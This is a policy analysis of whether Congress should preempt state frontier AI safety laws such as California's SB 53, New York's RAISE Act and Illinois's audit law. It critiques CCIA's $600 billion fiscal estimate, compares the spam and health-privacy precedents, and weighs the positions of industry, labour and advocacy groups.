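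Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. The figure doesn't measure those costs, and his example is a California privacy rule on algorithms. A small business that uses a chatbot, such as a bakery, has no duties under SB 53.

This is a problem for supporters of preemption. A narrow clause like the FRONTIER Act's would leave nearly all of those 131 laws in force, so it would do little for most worried businesses. A clause broad enough to help them would remove state rules on privacy or discrimination that no frontier safety bill replaces.

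### How CCIA reached $600 billion

CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its estimate, by chief economist Trevor Wagener, covers 2026 to 2035 and has two parts.

The smaller part is $39 billion in cheaper federal contracts:

1. The government spends about $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting.
2. Workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
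3. Preemption raises AI use among contractors by 20%, and 20% of 15% is 3%.
4. Competition makes contractors pass on the whole saving, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

The third step works only if 20 more workers out of every 100 start using AI. If 40 already use it and that number grows by a fifth, only eight more start. The productivity gain is then 1.2%, and the saving is about $16 billion.

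The larger part is $561 billion in extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It spreads that growth over the decade, which gives about $3.2 trillion of extra output, and assumes the government collects 17.3% of it.

CCIA's main error is crediting preemption with all of this growth. Its table compares the economy under preemption to a baseline without the Penn Wharton gain, as if state laws would otherwise wipe out that gain. Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI as a whole. For that forecast, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton studied the tasks in 784 occupations and how quickly people had adopted earlier technologies.

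The extra tax would be $56 billion if a tenth of AI's growth depended on preemption, and less than $6 billion if a hundredth did. Nobody has measured the real share. For frontier safety laws it is probably tiny, because a business can adopt AI just as quickly whether or not Alder has published a safety framework.

CCIA attributes more money to preemption alone than either Penn Wharton or Third Way attributes to AI as a whole. Penn Wharton's own estimate was that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, and it called any such projection premature. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* puts the reduction in debt at about $435 billion by 2035.

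The assumption of a fixed tax share is also doubtful. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that a Yale team's model shows little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI speeds up growth only slowly, while CCIA's table shows an extra $47 billion that year.

Six months before the $600 billion estimate, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The figure more than doubled mainly because CCIA changed how it counted growth. The first estimate added the same $120 billion of output every year, or $1.2 trillion over the decade. In the second, the yearly gain rises from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. Differing state laws might well delay some AI products, as CCIA argues, but neither calculation measures that delay.

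### Risks and rules that cross state lines

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is the best argument for a federal law. A pathogen designed with Alder's model could kill people in states that have no frontier law, and New York's law doesn't cover a model with no link to New York.

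A federal minimum standard would protect people in every state just as well as one that also bars stricter state laws. To justify barring stricter laws, supporters have to show that one state's extra rules harm people in other states.

Some state rules could affect people in other states. Suppose a state banned the release of any new frontier model until six months after its safety tests. Alder would have to block users in that state or delay the model everywhere. If it chose the delay, people in the other 49 states would wait because of a law they had no vote on. Adding a page to a framework or reporting stolen weights to Illinois would not delay a release.

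A ceiling on state release rules is therefore much easier to defend than one on state disclosure rules. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does nearly the opposite. It bars state disclosure and audit rules but doesn't expressly bar a law that requires a shutdown switch.

The same distinction answers much of the complaint that California makes policy for the country. Texans can't vote for California's legislature, but SB 53 gives them published safety plans and doesn't keep any model from them. California is also no longer alone, as CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If Congress blocked all these laws without replacing them, Texans would have no rule at all, rather than one written by their own representatives. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes this point about the wider debate, describing the real alternative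 to state laws as "essentially zero enduring federal AI law".

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned that America could regulate itself "into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk. According to the New York State Senate piece, China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and is catching up anyway. China's example shows that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but it doesn't fully answer Houchin, because China's rules are national. A better reply is that only three states have frontier safety laws, and one set of documents satisfies most of their requirements.

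### Expertise and secrets

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no private company can match. States lack these resources too. A state official checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon would need classified information that federal law bars most people from seeing.

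Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, adds that federal agencies have decades of experience writing detailed technical rules. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, so the system depends on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards". Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He also describes the framework xAI published under SB 53 as cursory and general, and says California has no realistic way to demand more.

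This is a strong argument for federal testing and licensing, but states can enforce most of the duties in their laws without access to secrets or weapons experts. California can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a large state can investigate a frontier developer.

Federal agencies may also not use the expertise they have. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

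On 12 June 2026, the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant Anthropic had to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock says the government was apparently caught by surprise and relied on possibly unlawful powers, with no due process for the company. He reasonably concludes that Congress should set up a proper federal system. But no state law obstructed the government, so the episode does not support preemption.

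### What states have done with their authority

Three states enacted frontier safety laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted none. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Utah Representative Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Congress's inaction is a very good argument against a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules, but a weaker one against a ceiling that comes with federal duties, because Congress would have acted by enacting those duties.

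States have also revised their rules quickly. California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York replaced most of the RAISE Act's text before the law took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, while updating a federal law can take years even when people generally agree on the change. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

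Speed doesn't always lead to stronger rules, though. California and New York both removed outside evaluation in late revisions. A federal agency could also be faster than a state, because it can change a regulation without waiting for a legislature. The FRONTIER Act gives up some of that advantage by letting its new Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

The claim that states gave Congress its model is true. Bullock says some of the June draft's transparency provisions come almost verbatim from SB 53. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism" and concludes that Congress should now adopt the state model and preempt state laws on the same risks.

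That conclusion is premature. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by early December 2026, New York's law starts in January, and large developers in Illinois don't need an audit until 2028. If Congress preempted the Illinois law in 2027, nobody would find out whether its broader audit catches problems that a federal audit misses.

The Constitution also limits state authority. Even after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a court could strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade too heavily. Illinois is probably the most vulnerable of the three states to such a challenge, since its audits will mostly examine companies based elsewhere. New York reduced its risk by requiring a link to the state.

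A court would find it much easier to strike down a state rule that delayed a model's release nationwide than a duty to publish a plan. The Constitution therefore already offers some protection against the state laws that would most justify a federal ceiling. But lawsuits are slow, and a company might delay a release for a year while waiting for a ruling.

### The federal spam law

In September 2003 California enacted a law that would have banned commercial email to people who hadn't agreed to receive it, starting on 1 January 2004. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message.

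Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December, and it took effect on the same day. It lets businesses email people until they opt out and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. It also displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception. Bullock reads this as a test of a state law's wording, which makes it narrower than the June draft's clause on laws "specifically regulating" AI development.

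California's ban on unsolicited email never took effect, and more than 20 years later the federal rule still lets senders email people until they opt out. This supports the fear that a weak federal standard that states can't exceed could last. Bullock worries that the June draft would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely. His concern applies more to the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, because only its preemption has no end date.

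The exception for deception has been useful. In 2025 Washington's Supreme Court broadly interpreted the state's ban on misleading subject lines in commercial email. Congress could write a similar exception into the FRONTIER Act to protect SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

But Congress had a better reason for uniform rules on spam. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so an honest business often couldn't tell which state's law applied to a message. Alder, by contrast, knows which states have frontier safety laws. State and federal rules also differed more on spam, since Congress replaced California's opt-in rule with an opt-out rule, while the House bill copies much of SB 53.

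### Health privacy

Congress took the other approach with medical records. In 1996 it gave itself until August 1999 to pass a health privacy law and told the federal health department to write rules if no law passed by then. Congress missed the deadline, and most hospitals and doctors have had to follow the department's rules since April 2003. Stricter state laws remain in force.

For example, the federal rule generally gives a clinic 30 days to provide a patient's records, while California requires copies within 15. A California clinic that meets the shorter deadline satisfies both. Unlike the federal rule, California law also lets patients sue over some leaks of their records.

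National insurers and pharmacy chains have worked under this system for more than 20 years. They pay lawyers to track the differences between states, but health care hasn't split into 50 separate markets. This is good evidence that a large industry can operate under a federal floor.

The health rule also limits how often anyone has to decide which law is stricter, because it displaces a state law only if that law is "contrary", meaning that nobody could obey both laws or that the state law obstructs the federal one. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could copy this test. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline could then remain in force alongside a 72-hour federal one, because a developer that met the federal deadline would usually meet both.

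The comparison is weaker for rules on releasing models. A hospital in Ohio treats mostly Ohio patients, so California's deadline for medical records doesn't affect it. But Alder releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state's release rule could affect all its customers. This difference hardly matters for published plans and incident reports.

### Who wants preemption, and on what terms

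OpenAI would accept yearly audits, whistleblower protection and mandatory federal tests of the most capable models before release, though the testers couldn't block it. In return, it wants Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". It argues that the biggest frontier problems are national or international, and that companies need certainty. Lehane says states shouldn't have to make national security decisions for the whole country. OpenAI's wording is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because it would also cover state laws that address the same risks without requiring disclosure, such as a law requiring a shutdown switch.

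Anthropic (2026) thinks transparency alone is no longer enough, so it would allow preemption only if Congress first enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. States would keep their other AI laws, and following the federal rules would not make a company immune from lawsuits.

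ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* takes nearly the same position, and some of its sentences are identical. It also says models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, because no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all weakened or worked around their own commitments.

CCIA wants a consistent national standard. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. The group also has a practical reason to prefer Congress, because it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026 and he signed it.

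EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Butler thinks ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash between federal and state law, so Congress wouldn't need to remove state protections broadly.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposes preemption of state authority over both the development and the use of AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, said the federation would applaud serious federal regulation but could not accept limits on states' efforts "to keep working people safe". The July bill would leave most state laws on workplace AI in place, so it threatens those efforts less than the June draft did.

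The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June were from both parties. Massachusetts Democrat Michael Moore and Ohio Republican Louis Blessing led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Fiefia signed, as did both sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. The lawmakers argue in the letter, hosted by ARI (2026), that states need to respond to harms to children, workers, artists and consumers, and that social media showed what happens when technology companies write their own rules.

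They also claimed that the June draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is wrong about frontier safety, since the draft had its own provisions for frameworks, incident reports and audits, but it is a fair criticism of the effect the draft would have had on state rules on training data or biased models.

Two days later, more than 130 organizations asked Congress for a strong federal floor, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) accepts that some of the draft's provisions are worthwhile but says Congress can pass them on their own merits.

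R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asks Congress to preempt some state AI laws temporarily while it develops a lasting national framework. This would give companies much of what they want before they accepted any federal duty, so they would have less reason to support a strict law later.

### What would make preemption a fair exchange

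Bullock judged the June draft "net-negative as written" because it would have removed far more state law than it replaced. His example is a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is more concerned about losing the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks grow and become harder to deny.

That last point is a forecast and could be wrong. White House pressure helped stop Utah's bill, and it may stop bills in other states too. But Illinois enacted an audit requirement after two larger states had dropped theirs, so it is reasonable to expect at least some states to go further.

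Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports and puts strong federal rules on the same subjects in their place. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did. A fair version would still need several changes:

- a ban on misleading statements as broad as California's;
- framework rules that cover all the risks from internal use;
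- an audit that checks everything the Illinois auditor would;
- power for the agency to lower thresholds as well as raise them;
- no gap between the end of a state duty and the start of the federal one.

Anthropic and ARI ask for more than a one-to-one replacement of state law. Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and tie penalties to worldwide revenue. It would also protect whistleblowers, which the bill does not. The bill is stricter than Anthropic's proposal on incident reports, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, but it would fail Anthropic's test overall. It would also fail ARI's test, because it normally lets a developer release a model that has not passed an evaluation.

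Demanding more in exchange for preemption makes sense as a bargaining position. Preemption is the main thing industry wants from Congress, and once companies have it they will have less reason to support stricter rules. The risk is that Congress passes nothing. Bullock warns that the executive branch would then keep handling dangerous models case by case, and the government would lose time it needs to hire and train experts.

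Congress can reduce that risk by making preemption conditional, which Hung (2026) discusses alongside federal baselines. Federal law would displace each state duty only once the matching federal duty was working, and the state duty would return if the federal system failed. For instance, if the Under Secretary missed the deadline for issuing minimum requirements for safety frameworks, California could keep enforcing its own framework rules until the Under Secretary issued them.
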